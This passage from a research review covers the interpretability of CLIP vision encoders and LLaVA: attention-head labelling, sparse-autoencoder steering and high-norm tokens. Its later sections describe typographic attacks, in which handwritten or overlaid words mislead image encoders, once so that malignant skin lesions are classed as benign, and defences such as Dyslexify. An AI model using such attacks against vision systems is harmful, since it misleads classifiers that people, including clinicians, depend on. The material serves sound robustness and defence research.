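The third step keeps the algorithm from picking both "a red image" and "a photo with red colours", because the second explains little once the first's contribution is removed.

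The pool held 3,498 image descriptions from ChatGPT. With each of the 64 heads represented by 60 descriptions and every other term replaced by its average, the encoder still classified 72.8% of ImageNet images correctly. Using common English words or random directions instead gave lower accuracy at every set size. The 60 directions therefore capture most of the information about ImageNet classes in a head's 768-dimensional contribution, although this test can't confirm that any single label is right.

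Some heads have lists with a single theme. Numbering layers from 0, the top descriptions for head 11 in layer 22 are about colour ("A charcoal gray color", "Sepia-toned photograph"), and those for head 1 in the same layer name shapes, such as an isosceles triangle and an oval. The list for head 11 in layer 21 describes photographs from Arizona, Alberta, Rio de Janeiro, Cyprus and Seoul. The list for head 10 in layer 23 includes both "Image with six subjects" and "An image of the number 3", so like the multimodal neurons, this head connects a thing with its written symbol. The list for head 8 in layer 22 contains single letters, and heads of this kind matter for images that contain words. Other lists have no obvious theme, such as the one for head 3 in layer 21, which includes a timekeeping mechanism, Canadian lakes, Andorra and a sports challenge.

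Gandelsman and colleagues suggest that such a head may have no coherent role, have one that no sentence in the pool describes, or make sense only together with other heads. The fixed pool also affects the results for heads that seem to have a clear role. After seeing the first results, the researchers had ChatGPT write more sentences about patterns they had found, such as more colours and letters. The pool therefore has many sentences that could match a head with some preference for colour, but none for a preference that nobody thought of.

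*Head Pursuit* (Basile, Maiorca and colleagues, 2025) applies a related greedy algorithm to heads in language models, using the model's output vocabulary as the fixed list. In Mistral-7B, reversing the sign of eight heads selected for country names hurt performance more on questions with a country as the answer than on other questions. The vocabulary is convenient but has the same weakness, since it limits descriptions of a head to single tokens.

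### Removing a cue and locating objects

If the labels are right, removing a head should remove the property it represents. Gandelsman and colleagues tested this on Waterbirds, a dataset of birds pasted onto backgrounds. CLIP tends to mistake a waterbird for a landbird when the background is land, so its accuracy is low for birds on the wrong background. Using the text descriptions, they picked out by hand the heads described as representing geography or type of place, and replaced those heads' contributions with averages. As a control, they removed ten random heads in each of five trials and kept the best result. The table gives the accuracy for the worst-classified group of birds in three OpenCLIP encoders.

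| Heads removed | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/14 | ViT-H/14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.6% | 47.7% | 37.2% |
| Ten random heads, best of five tries | 52.3% | 57.7% | 37.0% |
| Location heads | 57.5% | 72.9% | 43.3% |

The labels clearly help in ViT-L. In ViT-B, the best random removal produced more than half of the gain, and in the largest model the gain is small. The background cue may be spread across more of the late heads in that model, or the descriptions may have missed some of the relevant heads.

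Grouping the terms by patch can locate an object. For instance, the researchers took the dot product of each patch's contribution with the embedding of "An image of a dog", subtracted the average map over all class names and applied a threshold. This correctly classified 75.2% of pixels as object or background on 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-drawn outlines, compared with 70.3% for GradCAM, a standard gradient-based method, and 65.7% for a map of raw attention weights. Unlike attention weights, the decomposition shows what information a head takes from each patch as well as how much.

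The two groupings can be combined to check a label. For a photograph containing the Eiffel Tower, the strongest description of head 13 in layer 22 is "Photo taken in Paris, France", and the patches that contribute to it are the ones showing the tower.

### Sparse autoencoders on CLIP

Heads are large units. A colour head has to represent every colour, and a location head has to represent both Cyprus and Seoul. A sparse autoencoder can divide the same vectors more finely, and it needs no list of texts beforehand. With *h* as the original vector, $\hat h$ as its reconstruction and *a* as the activations of the features, the basic form of training minimises

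$$\mathcal{L}(h) = \lVert h-\hat h\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\,\lVert a\rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations, which penalizes every active feature, so a larger λ leaves fewer features active. Newer versions replace this penalty with a limit on the number of active features. A TopK autoencoder keeps only the *k* largest activations for each vector. BatchTopK keeps the *n* × *k* largest in a batch of *n* vectors, so a complicated image can use more features than a plain one. A Matryoshka autoencoder has nested dictionaries, and the smallest must reconstruct the vector alone, which encourages it to learn general features first.

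Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, trained autoencoders on every layer of CLIP's ViT-B/32 encoder. Each had 49,152 features for vectors of 768 numbers. To find out whether a feature controls CLIP's output, they set its activation to a high value on all the image's tokens, let the encoder finish, and compared the image vector with 5,000 words. A softmax turned the similarities into probabilities. With $P_i(v)$ as the probability of word *v* for image *i*, and $\tilde P_i(v)$ as its probability after the change, a feature's steerability is

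$$S = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{v}\big(\tilde P_i(v)-P_i(v)\big)^2$$

The score is close to 1 if all the probability moves to one word that had almost none before, and about 1/*n* if it spreads evenly over *n* such words. The researchers called a feature steerable if it scored above 0.1, which corresponds to an even spread over fewer than about ten words.

In the last layer, 1,322 of 12,000 sampled features (11%) passed, and about 100 moved nearly all the probability to a single word. One of these produces "dragon" for any image. Another feature spreads the probability over words connected with helicopters, such as "aircraft" and "rescue". Most features had no effect or a diffuse one. Joseph and colleagues suggest that these features might not affect CLIP's output, might work only in combination with others, or might have no fitting word among the 5,000. The last possibility is the fixed-list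 problem again, this time in testing the features rather than learning them.

Steering a quarter of the features reached about 550 of the 5,000 words, compared with about 50 for a quarter of the network's own units. Much of this advantage comes from the dictionary's size, because the share of steerable units was similar with and without the autoencoder but the dictionary has far more units. A high score also doesn't guarantee that a feature has a single meaning, since one that promoted only "carrot" and "organization" would score well.

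Suppressing features had more modest effects. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, hair colour misleads CLIP about gender. Switching off features for blond hair in layer 7 or 8 raised accuracy for the worst-classified group from 77.8% to 81.1%. On Waterbirds, the best layer raised worst-group accuracy only from 22.4% to 24.6%, or to 36.6% when the researchers accepted a loss of up to four points in other groups. Finer units therefore don't automatically make a cue easier to remove, and a background that fills most of the picture may be spread over very many features. But these results come from a smaller encoder than the ViT-L above, so they don't show that removing heads works better in general. Writing in images was easier to suppress. Switching off 495 features raised accuracy on three sets of images with misleading words on them, from 66% to 72%, from 63% to 67% and from 54% to 79%,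 and lowered ImageNet accuracy by 0.7 points.

### Changing what LLaVA describes

A change in the encoder can also affect a multimodal language model's answers. In *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025) trained a Matryoshka autoencoder on tokens from LLaVA-1.5's encoder, at the layer whose output LLaVA uses. They inserted it between the encoder and the projector, so the projector received reconstructed tokens. Then they set one feature to a chosen value on every token and left the projector and language backbone unchanged.

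In one test, the model received a blank white image and a request for a short love poem. As the researchers raised a feature that responds to pencils, the poem took on attributes of pencils and eventually was only about pencils. They could also remove objects from the model's descriptions. Given a photograph of knives and strawberries on a cutting board, LLaVA described the knives as wooden utensils when the knife feature was moderately negative, and omitted them when it was strongly negative. It still described the board and the strawberries correctly. In the same way, it described a laptop as a computer monitor and then omitted it.

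To test more features, the team steered 1,000 of them, one at a time, on the white image and asked LLaVA to name the image's contents in one word. The team then used CLIP to measure the similarity between each answer and the images that most activate the steered feature. Steering raised the average similarity from 0.212 to 0.259. Random pairs of images and class names score 0.185 and correct pairs score 0.283, so the increase was about half the gap between random and correct pairs. Results on photographs were similar.

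This is strong evidence that the projector and backbone can read a feature's direction, but weaker evidence about how they normally use it. The researchers gave every token the same activation, which no ordinary picture of a pencil would do. Strong suppression also makes activations negative, which never happens in normal use of this type of autoencoder, so the backbone has probably never processed tokens in that range.

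Pach and colleagues also compared the features with the encoder's own units. Their monosemanticity score is the average similarity of pairs of images, measured with a separate encoder and weighted towards pairs that both activate the unit strongly. When human judges chose between two units, their choice matched the score in 79% of 1,000 comparisons. The best features scored 1.00, while the best of the encoder's own units scored 0.01. The gap is partly due to the measure. The encoder's units all score about 0.0135, as expected of units that are active to some degree on every image. When similarity was measured with CLIP instead of DINOv2, the average score was 0.48 for the encoder's units and about 0.5 to 0.6 for the features.

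### What the dictionary leaves out

An autoencoder explains only the part of a vector that it reconstructs. With about 20 active features, Pach and colleagues' autoencoders recovered between 64% and 79% of the variance in the class token, depending on the layer and dictionary size. No feature represents the remainder, so a search through the features will miss any detail there that matters for safety. In the LLaVA experiments, the projector did not receive the remainder either.

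The features become less monosemantic as this error falls. In one set of tests on the encoder's last layer, autoencoders with one active feature per image had an average monosemanticity score of 0.37 but recovered only 31% of the variance. With 50 active features, they recovered 75%, but the average score fell to 0.07. Dictionary size also affects monosemanticity. For a Matryoshka autoencoder on the last layer, the average score rose from 0.16 to 0.23 as the dictionary grew to four times the width of the vector, then fell to 0.13 at 64 times, even though the best features kept improving.

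A list of features is therefore one description of the encoder among several, and a concept may be missing because of the dictionary's training settings. These comparisons vary the settings but not the random starting point, so they don't measure how much a dictionary would change if the same training were repeated. Within one dictionary, the features are mostly distinct: of about 75 million pairs, only 16,000 shared any of their 16 most activating images.

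### Why findings about the class token may not carry over

Most of the monosemanticity scores and reconstruction figures come from autoencoders trained on class tokens. LLaVA discards the class token, so Pach and colleagues had to train a separate autoencoder on other tokens for their LLaVA experiments. The two kinds of token differ considerably.

- **Layers.** LLaVA takes its patch tokens one layer before the end. Of the 64 heads in the text-based decomposition, the 16 in the last layer act after that point, including the counting head. The corresponding heads of LLaVA's encoder can't affect what the language model receives.
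- **Labels.** The matrix *P* maps the class token into caption space because training made it do so. Training never asked it to map patch tokens there. One can write a patch token as the same kind of sum over heads and MLPs, but a sentence that matches a term in it is weaker evidence of what the term means.
- **Density.** Joseph and colleagues found 300 to 700 active features on a patch token, with more at the centre of the image, compared with 20 to 50 on a token in the language model GPT-2. The class token used few features in early layers and many from about layer 6. The counts depend on the sparsity setting, but under the same method the two kinds of token behave differently.
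- **Interventions.** *Beyond Interpretability* (2025) improves CLIP's zero-shot accuracy by steering the class token in the last layer, with smaller gains on ViT-L/14 than on ViT-B/16. The same change would have no effect at all on LLaVA-1.5.

### Patch tokens with very large norm

A few patch tokens, mostly on uniform background, have a norm (vector length) several times larger than the rest. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) studied them mainly in DINOv2, the encoder trained without text. In its largest version, 2.4% of tokens had a norm above 150, while most were below 100. The large norms appeared around layer 15 of 40, after a third of the training, and only in the three largest of six model sizes. OpenCLIP has such tokens too, even in its smaller ViT-B version.

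The team trained linear probes on single tokens to see what these vectors contain. The probes identified a token's position 41.7% of the time for ordinary tokens but only 22.8% of the time for high-norm tokens, and they also reconstructed the patch's pixels less accurately from high-norm tokens. High-norm tokens gave better results when the probe had to classify the whole image from one randomly chosen token. On a dataset of car models, they gave 85.2% accuracy, compared with 10.8% for ordinary tokens and 91.5% for the class token. On ImageNet the gap was much smaller, with 69.0% for high-norm tokens and 65.8% for ordinary ones.

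Darcet and colleagues conclude that a large encoder learns to recognise patches that add little to their neighbours, discards their contents and uses the space to store information about the whole image. They tested this by training models with a few extra tokens, called registers, which belong to no patch and are dropped at the end. The high norms disappeared from the patch tokens. In DINOv2, this improved a method that finds objects from the encoder's features from 35.3% to 55.4% on one dataset. In OpenCLIP, the same method became slightly worse, falling from 38.8% to 37.1%, so large norms do not always limit such methods.

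Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025) showed in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* that retraining is unnecessary. They traced the high norms in an OpenCLIP encoder to the MLP of layer 6, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active on exactly these tokens. They could move the high norms to any position by copying the neurons' highest activation to the token there and setting it to zero elsewhere. Moving the norms to an added empty token left zero-shot accuracy at 71.3%. Switching the neurons off lowered accuracy by about 20 points, so the encoder needs these large values somewhere. The neurons also complicate the previous section's search for meanings, since they serve a function in the encoder but don't respond to any particular visual content.

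Jiang and colleagues used the same method to confirm that a patch loses its contents when it takes on this role. When they moved the high norms onto patches with misleading words, the share of images that CLIP misclassified because of the words fell from 50.5% to 7.5%. Painting over the words gave almost the same result, 7.6%.

Papers use different thresholds for deciding which token norms are outliers. Fixed cutoffs for CLIP-style encoders range from 60 to 100, depending on the model and the researchers. *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (2026) instead counts the top 2% of norms in each model as outliers. This makes models with different scales comparable, but it finds outliers even in a model whose norms are all similar. The choice of threshold also matters for security work that uses token norms as a sign of backdoors.

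### Features that stay in place and features that move

*Beyond Semantics* (Ro, Choi and Kim, 2026) reports that high-norm tokens contain recognisable features. It examines how much of the image a feature draws on, since a feature labelled "dog" might respond to a whole dog or to a small area of fur. The test uses two crops of the same image, one shifted by a single patch to the right and down. Where the crops overlap, each patch has the same pixels in both, and only its surroundings and its position in the frame differ. A feature that depends on the patch itself should activate on the same patches in both crops.

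The researchers treat a feature's activations over the shared patches as a distribution, $M_1$ for one crop and $M_2$ for the other. They compute the earth mover's distance between the two, which is the least total movement needed to turn one into the other. The Contextual Dependency Score averages this over the five images that activate the feature most:

$$\mathrm{CDS} = \frac{1}{5D}\sum_{m=1}^{5}\mathrm{EMD}\big(M_1^{(m)},M_2^{(m)}\big)$$

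*D*, the diagonal of the shared region, makes encoders with different numbers of patches comparable. In CLIP ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the type of encoder used in LLaVA-1.5, 22,323 features had low scores and 10,445 had high scores. Ro and colleagues call the low-scoring features local and the high-scoring ones global. The high-norm tokens also move unpredictably under the one-patch shift, and the global features are about 19 times as active on them as on other tokens.

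To see what each group contributes, the team subtracted that group's part of the reconstruction from the patch tokens and trained linear probes on what remained. The probes classified ImageNet images and labelled regions of ADE20K scenes, where the score is the average overlap between predicted and true regions.

| CLIP encoder | Features removed | ImageNet accuracy | ADE20K overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
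| ViT-B/16 | none | 74.8% | 25.9% |
| | global | 75.5% | 26.0% |
| | local | 64.9% | 11.7% |
| ViT-L/14 | none | 80.8% | 26.7% |
| | global | 81.3% | 26.4% |
| | local | 78.3% | 13.9% |
| ViT-L/14, 336 pixels | none | 80.7% | 24.9% |
| | global | 82.1% | 24.0% |
| | local | 82.9% | 15.5% |

Labelling regions clearly depends on the local features. Classification in the 336-pixel encoder is the exception, because removing either group of features improves it. Each group evidently contains enough information to identify the object, and a linear probe can identify it more easily when the other group is removed. The two groups are also less distinct in this encoder, because its local features are more active on high-norm tokens than on ordinary ones. The reverse is true in the other two encoders.

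The score measures whether a feature stays in place, which only indirectly indicates how much of the image it draws on. A feature equally active on every patch would hardly change between the crops, so it would count as local even if it described the whole scene. The tokens also come from the encoder's last layer, where CLIP's training objective doesn't depend on the patch outputs. LLaVA takes its tokens one layer earlier, so the exact numbers may differ for those tokens.

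### High-norm tokens in the language backbone

LLaVA passes the high-norm tokens to its language model along with the rest. *To Sink or Not to Sink* (Luo, Fan and colleagues, 2025) reports three to five tokens per image with a norm above 100 in LLaVA-1.5-7B. During answer generation, each received 1.13% of the language model's attention on average, compared with 0.15% for an ordinary visual token. Language models also produce their own attention sinks, tokens that attract much attention for little apparent reason, and LLaVA's language model turns some visual tokens into sinks this way. These are separate from the high-norm tokens that come from the encoder, which have large values in dimensions 982, 2494 and 3263 of the language model's vectors. The language model's own sinks have large values in dimensions 1415 and 2533.

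Luo and colleagues interpreted the tokens by passing them through the backbone with attention between visual tokens switched off and looking at the words it predicted. On 300 pictures of cats and 300 of people, the high-norm tokens produced words for the main subject far more often than other tokens did. They then gave the model either only the high-norm tokens or only the others. With just the few high-norm tokens, the model did well on questions that require an overall impression of a simple image. It did better with only the other tokens when the questions were detailed and the images crowded.

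Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026) reach nearly the opposite conclusion about the same model in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode?*. They averaged the high-norm tokens of each image and compared the averages across 1,000 images. The averages had a cosine similarity above 0.99, so the tokens seemed almost identical whatever the image showed. They report that the backbone makes little use of these tokens. Deleting them changed the average benchmark score from 52.7 to 52.8.

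Differences in measurement may explain some of the conflict. Fan and colleagues used a cutoff of 75, which admits more tokens than a cutoff of 100. Cosine similarity is also insensitive to small differences between vectors with a few huge entries. Suppose each vector consists of a shared part of length 100 and an image-specific part of length 10, which is at right angles to the shared part and to the specific parts of other images. The similarity between two images is then 100² / (100² + 10²), or 0.99, although the specific part may still identify the subject. A probe or a decoding method can pick up such a small part, which would explain how nearly identical vectors could yield the words for cats and people. It would not explain why one team measured seven times the normal attention and the other found that the tokens were neglected.

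The deletion result is harder to dismiss, and a different experiment supports it. Jiang and colleagues used their extra token in the encoder of LLaVA-Llama-3-8B but did not pass it to the language model. The language model therefore no longer received the high-norm tokens, yet the average over eight benchmarks stayed at 46.2. For LLaVA-type models on standard benchmarks, the most plausible reading on present evidence is that these tokens can hold a usable summary of the image but are dispensable, because hundreds of other tokens show the same subject. They could still help with particular kinds of question.

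Even if the answers don't depend on them, the tokens affect how people interpret the model. People often map the backbone's attention over an image to show which part an answer relies on. With the original encoder, these maps have bright spots on empty background, which a reader could mistake for evidence that the model attended to the wrong place. Adding the extra token removed the spots. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the cleaner map showed that the model really was attending to the wrong part of the picture when asked about the man closest to the camera.

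## How written words take over CLIP's image representation

In 2021, the researchers who found CLIP's multimodal neurons taped a paper label reading "iPod" to an apple, and CLIP classified the apple as an iPod. According to Gizmodo, CLIP was more confident in its answer with the label than without it. OpenAI called this a typographic attack and noted that it requires only pen and paper.

*Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks* measured how often such attacks succeed. The researchers overlaid 1,000 ImageNet images with text repeated at eight fixed positions, which changed about 7% to 8% of the pixels. When the text was "trash", a linear classifier on CLIP's features labelled 95.4% of the images "waste container". "Shark" produced "great white shark" for 62.2% of images, "meow" produced "Siamese cat" for 46.5%, and "$$$" produced "piggy bank" for 36.4%. "Meow" and "$$$" don't name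 the classes they produce, so these attacks exploit associations between writing and objects, like those in the multimodal neurons. A random word would probably succeed less often, because the researchers chose these attacks by looking for text that strongly activated particular neurons, or by trying short class names until they found effective ones.

The team compared these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower to name the colour of printed letters when the letters spell a different colour. CLIP uses the same amount of computation on every image, so it can't slow down, and its error rate on such images is very high.

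### A clock that becomes a taxi

Westerhoff, Purelku and colleagues (2025), in *SCAM*, give the example of a clock photographed beside a note with the word "taxi" on it. With "clock" and "taxi" as the only candidate labels, the CLIP-style encoder gives "taxi" 87.6% and "clock" 12.4%. Let *x* be the image's vector and $y_{\mathrm{taxi}}$ and $y_{\mathrm{clock}}$ the vectors of the two labels, all of length 1. At a scale of 100, the softmax for two labels is

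$$p(\mathrm{taxi}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-100\,(x\cdot y_{\mathrm{taxi}}-x\cdot y_{\mathrm{clock}})}}$$

Setting this to 0.876 gives a difference in cosine similarity of ln(0.876 / 0.124) / 100, or about 0.02. For example, the similarities could be 0.23 for "clock" and 0.25 for "taxi". Suppose that when the word is covered, they are 0.25 for "clock" and 0.19 for "taxi". "Clock" then receives 1 / (1 + e⁻⁶), or 99.8%. In this example, the word only has to shift the difference by 0.08 to turn a near-certain "clock" into a fairly confident "taxi".

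A small note can do this because each patch contributes separately to a label's score, as in the decomposition into heads and patches. Patches that show the clock mostly favour "clock", and patches that show the note can favour "taxi". The label changes when the note's contributions outweigh the clock's, even if the clock's contributions stay the same.

The answer "taxi" is weak evidence that the encoder has failed to recognise the clock, because the classifier has to choose between a label for the object and one for the writing, and neither describes the whole picture. A caption such as "a clock next to a note that says taxi" might match the image better than either label. The attack still matters in practice because a classifier with a fixed list of labels returns the wrong label.

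### Matched photographs with and without the word

SCAM contains 1,162 photographs that nine people took with their smartphones in homes, shops and streets. Each shows an object and a sticky note with an unrelated English word or phrase handwritten on it. The dataset covers 660 object labels and 206 attack words, including traffic terms such as "pedestrian" and "no left turn". The largest earlier dataset of this kind, RTA-100, has 1,000 images but only 100 objects and 100 words.

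Westerhoff and colleagues made two altered copies of each photograph. For NoSCAM, they painted over the word with the colour of the note. For SynthSCAM, they put the word back in a printed font and the original ink colour. Because the scene stays the same, any difference in accuracy between the versions must come from the writing.

The team tested 99 encoders. For every image, it compared the image vector with two text vectors, one for the object's name and one for the attack word, and took the more similar one as the encoder's answer. Each text vector was an average over sentence templates such as "a photo of a clock". Random guessing would score 50%. Accuracy was on average 26 percentage points lower with the handwritten word, and 36 points lower with the printed word, than with the word covered up.

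The accuracy of OpenAI's ViT-L/14 at 336 pixels, the encoder in LLaVA-1.5, fell from 99.2% to 33.9% when the images contained handwritten words and to 26.4% when the words were printed. So in about two thirds of the handwritten cases, its image vector was closer to the written word than to the object. Only two of the 99 encoders scored lower on the handwritten images, and both were OpenAI ResNets.

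Westerhoff and colleagues conclude that synthetic attacks, which use digital text, are a good substitute for real ones. For encoders with at least 90% accuracy on the clean images, an average of 359 handwritten words succeeded, and 341 of these also succeeded as digital text. Another 154 words succeeded only as digital text. Digital attacks therefore reproduce nearly all the real failures but overestimate how often they occur.

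### Training data, patches and the size of the writing

Training data makes a large difference. The table shows ViT-B/16 encoders that the OpenCLIP project trained on different image-caption datasets. The names of the released weights include the number of image-caption pairs each run processed, counting repeats.

| Training data | Pairs processed | Word covered | Handwritten word |
|---|---|---|---|
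| CommonPool, text filter | 1 billion | 98.4% | 91.8% |
| CommonPool, unfiltered | 1 billion | 98.0% | 88.7% |
| CommonPool, CLIP filter | 1 billion | 98.5% | 71.2% |
| DataComp, smaller version | 1 billion | 98.2% | 80.1% |
| DataComp, larger version | 13 billion | 99.1% | 68.4% |
| LAION-2B | 34 billion | 98.7% | 69.2% |

The text filter keeps pairs whose captions overlap with ImageNet class names. The CLIP filter keeps pairs that OpenAI's ViT-L/14 rates as similar, and Westerhoff and colleagues suggest that this passes that encoder's weakness on to the new one. Plausibly, an encoder that recognizes text well gives a high rating to an image with its caption written in it, so the filter selects images that train the new encoder to recognize text too. OpenAI's ViT-B/16, trained on the company's private data, scored only 39.7% with handwriting.

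The amount of training probably also matters, since the larger DataComp run did worse than the smaller one. Some of the most robust encoders may never have learned to read. ViT-B/32 encoders trained on a medium-sized part of CommonPool scored about 88% to 91% on clean images and 90% to 91% on handwritten ones. The attack didn't reduce their accuracy, but they were also clearly worse at recognising objects. An encoder can therefore score high on SCAM either because it separates words from objects well or because it can't read, and the benchmark doesn't distinguish between the two.

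Encoders with smaller patches tend to be more susceptible to written words, perhaps because they resolve letters better. ViT-B/32 and ViT-B/16 differ mainly in patch size, with ViT-B/16 using the smaller patches. On the handwritten images, OpenAI's versions had accuracies of 60.8% and 39.7% respectively, and the LAION-2B versions 74.7% and 69.2%. The order was reversed for the LAION-400M versions, at 63.5% and 68.9%. Higher resolution doesn't always reduce accuracy either. SigLIP's ViT-B/16 improved from 81.4% at the standard resolution to 85.7% at 512 pixels.

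Two differences between architectures are harder to interpret. OpenAI's vision transformers averaged 43.6% and its ResNets 35.8%, but without ViT-B/32 the transformers' average drops to 37.9%. SigLIP encoders averaged 75.8%, compared with 69.0% for CLIP encoders trained on the same data, but this compares only two models of each kind. The SigLIP models that Google trained on its own data did better, with 81% to 90%. The list doesn't include SigLIP-2, the encoder in Qwen3-VL.

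Averaged over all 99 encoders, accuracy fell as the written note took up more of the image. An encoder's parameter count had no clear relationship to how much accuracy it lost.

### Tracing the word to particular heads

The first defences all involved training. In 2022, Materzyńska, Torralba and Bau learned a matrix that projects CLIP's vectors into a space with less information about writing, and Ilharco and colleagues fine-tuned the model itself. Defense-Prefix, by Azuma and Matsui (2023), doesn't change the image encoder. It learns an extra token to place before the class name in the text encoder's input. This can help when CLIP compares images with labels, but it can't protect LLaVA-1.5, which doesn't use CLIP's text encoder.

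Hufe, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Dyslexify*, looked instead for the parts of the image encoder that transmit the writing. They wrote the name of a wrong class at a random position on each of a set of photographs from ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet. At every layer of five OpenCLIP encoders, from ViT-B to ViT-bigG, they trained two linear probes on the class token, one to predict the object and the other to predict the written word.

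The object probe improved gradually from layer to layer. The word probe was inaccurate in the first half of the network, then improved abruptly and exceeded 99% accuracy in the last layer. The class token of an attacked image thus contains information about both the object and the word, which supports the view that the encoder adds the word without erasing the object. The probes' accuracy tended to rise after attention and fall after MLPs, so Hufe and colleagues concentrated on attention heads.

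To find heads that attend to writing, they took 10,000 photographs with little text of their own and added words at the bottom centre, in the two lowest rows of patches. For head *h* in layer *l*, let $A^{h,l}_t(x)$ be the attention from the class token to patch *t* in image *x*, and let $m_t$ be 1 for patches with writing and 0 for the rest. The typographic attention score is

$$T_{h,l} = \sum_{x}\frac{\sum_t m_t\,A^{h,l}_t(x)}{\sum_t A^{h,l}_t(x)}$$

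Dividing by the number of images gives the average share of a head's patch attention that falls on the writing. The sums leave out the class token's attention to itself. If a head puts 0.5 of its attention on the class token, 0.3 on patches with writing and 0.2 on other patches, the image adds 0.3 / (0.3 + 0.2) = 0.6 to the score. In ViT-B, a few heads, all in the second half of the network, scored more than two standard deviations above the mean. The word probe's accuracy rose sharply only after the layers that contained these heads.

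This score has a weakness, because the writing is always in the same place. A head that looks at the bottom of every image would score highly even if it had nothing to do with text. The next stage can filter out such heads, since it tests what each head does to the classification:

1. Rank all heads by their score and start with an empty set.
2. Take the next head, switch it off together with the heads already in the set, and measure accuracy on clean and attacked images.
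3. Skip the head if switching it off does not improve accuracy on attacked images.
4. Otherwise add it to the set, unless the total loss on clean images would reach one percentage point, in which case stop.
5. Also stop after ten skips in a row.

The resulting sets contain only 8 of 144 heads in ViT-B, 29 of 288 in ViT-L and 26 of 576 in ViT-bigG. To switch a head off, Dyslexify zeroes the head's contribution to the class token but leaves its contributions to the patch tokens unchanged. It makes this change once, with no further training, and the encoder then runs at its usual speed.

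A second experiment tests whether the selected heads really carry the word. Hufe and colleagues fixed the share of attention that the class token pays to itself at a value α between 0 and 1, and rescaled its attention to the patches so that everything still added up to 1:

$$A' = \Big(\alpha,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_1}{\sum_t A_t},\ \dots,\ (1-\alpha)\,\frac{A_n}{\sum_t A_t}\Big)$$

These heads take all their information from the patches at α = 0 and none at α = 1. Raising α made the attacks less effective, and lowering it made them more effective. This is stronger evidence than the probes provide, because changing the flow of information through these heads changed the answer in both directions. Without any intervention, the highest-scoring head in ViT-B attends more to the patches when an image contains text, which is similar to lowering α.

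### What Dyslexify gains and costs

Dyslexify raised accuracy on RTA-100 by 12 to 17 points, depending on the encoder. It raised accuracy by 15 to 22 points on PAINT, a set of 110 photographs with sticky notes, and by 9 to 31 points on Disentangling, a similar set of 180 photographs. The attacked pictures in ImageNet-100 are copies of the clean ones with misleading words added, so the two can be compared directly. For ViT-L, the words lowered accuracy from 79.8% to 51.9%, and Dyslexify brought it back to 72.2%. Across the five encoders, it recovered between 60% and 73% of the loss. The rest may come from heads outside the set or from indirect routes.

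On clean ImageNet-100 images, the change ranged from a gain of 0.6 points to a loss of 0.7. The loss was sometimes larger on data not used to choose the heads. ViT-L lost 1.7 points on a set of aircraft types and 1.2 on a set of foods.

Hufe and colleagues also tested a much simpler defence. They used a text detector to find the writing in each image, then blurred it before passing the image to the encoder. This was more accurate than Dyslexify on attacked ImageNet-100 images for all five encoders. It reached 75.1% for ViT-L and 79.6% for ViT-G, compared with Dyslexify's 68.8% for ViT-G. Accuracy on clean images changed by less than 0.3 points. Blurring requires running a detector on every image, while Dyslexify adds no computation after the initial search. Still, someone who only wants accurate labels and can run the detector has little reason to prefer Dyslexify, whose advantage is the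 evidence it provides about how the encoder works internally.

The skin-lesion experiment applies Dyslexify to WhyLesionCLIP, a medical encoder built on OpenCLIP's ViT-L. The team added misleading labels to images of skin lesions, for example to make a malignant lesion look benign to the classifier. On one melanoma dataset, the labels lowered accuracy from 84.1% to 62.1%. Dyslexify raised it back to 81.4% and left accuracy on clean images at 84.4%. On ISIC2019, a larger dataset with the same two categories, accuracy fell from 77.8% to 55.2% and recovered to 70.9%. Gains were smaller on two datasets with seven or eight diagnoses, but the encoder's accuracy there was only 32% and 36% even on clean images. The experiment shows that medical training doesn't remove the weakness, though it didn't measure how often misleading writing would appear in a clinic.

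No one has yet tested Dyslexify against an attacker who knows about it, so the reported gains apply to attacks that people designed for the unprotected encoder. Hufe and colleagues argue that such a test isn't feasible because an attacker can't use gradients to optimise a word written on an image. But an attacker could try many words, fonts and positions and keep whatever works, much as the 2021 team searched through class names.

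### Random directions inside each head

Attention weights show which patches a head attends to, but not what it copies from them. A head may attend to a patch containing text and copy little from it. In *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (July 2026), Liu, Ye and colleagues developed a score that includes both where a head attends and what it copies.

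For each token *j*, a head computes a content vector $v_j$, and the head's output *o* is the average of these vectors weighted by the class token's attention $A_j$. Liu and colleagues draw a random direction *u* and measure how far the output points along it, $F(u) = o\cdot u$. They then ask how much this would change if the head attended slightly more to token *j*. With $s_j$ as the raw attention score before the softmax, the answer is

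$$\frac{\partial F(u)}{\partial s_j} = A_j\,\big(v_j\cdot u - F(u)\big)$$

The attribution is large when the head attends to the token and the token's content along *u* exceeds the head's average. For example, if $A_j$ is 0.2, the token's value along *u* is 3 and the average is 1, the attribution is 0.4. Liu and colleagues set negative attributions to zero and average the rest separately over patches with and without writing. If these averages are *a* and *b*, the head's score is *a* / (*a* + *b*), so a head that draws equally on both kinds of patch has a score of 0.5. They average this score over many directions and 1,280 ImageNet images with added text. They then select heads that score well above the others in their layer, by default by one standard deviation. The text appears at all four borders equally often to avoid favouring heads that always attend to one edge.

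The method requires the location of the text but no class labels. It searches only the last fifth of the encoder's layers and takes under a minute on one GPU for each of the five encoders tested. After selecting the heads, Liu and colleagues apply Dyslexify's attention shift to them, with α = 1.

Random directions can identify heads that respond to written words. Liu and colleagues compare the procedure to a lottery in which one of many directions will happen to align with the concept of writing. If each direction had a 1% chance of aligning, 299 directions would give a 95% chance of at least one match. A match is more likely in a head's output than in the residual stream because the output has far fewer dimensions. But the final score averages over all the directions, so a few chance matches can't account for it.

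A short calculation gives a simpler explanation. If the entries of *u* are independent and normally distributed with variance 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of dimensions, then the positive part of the attribution averages to

$$\frac{A_j\,\lVert v_j-o\rVert}{\sqrt{2\pi d}}$$

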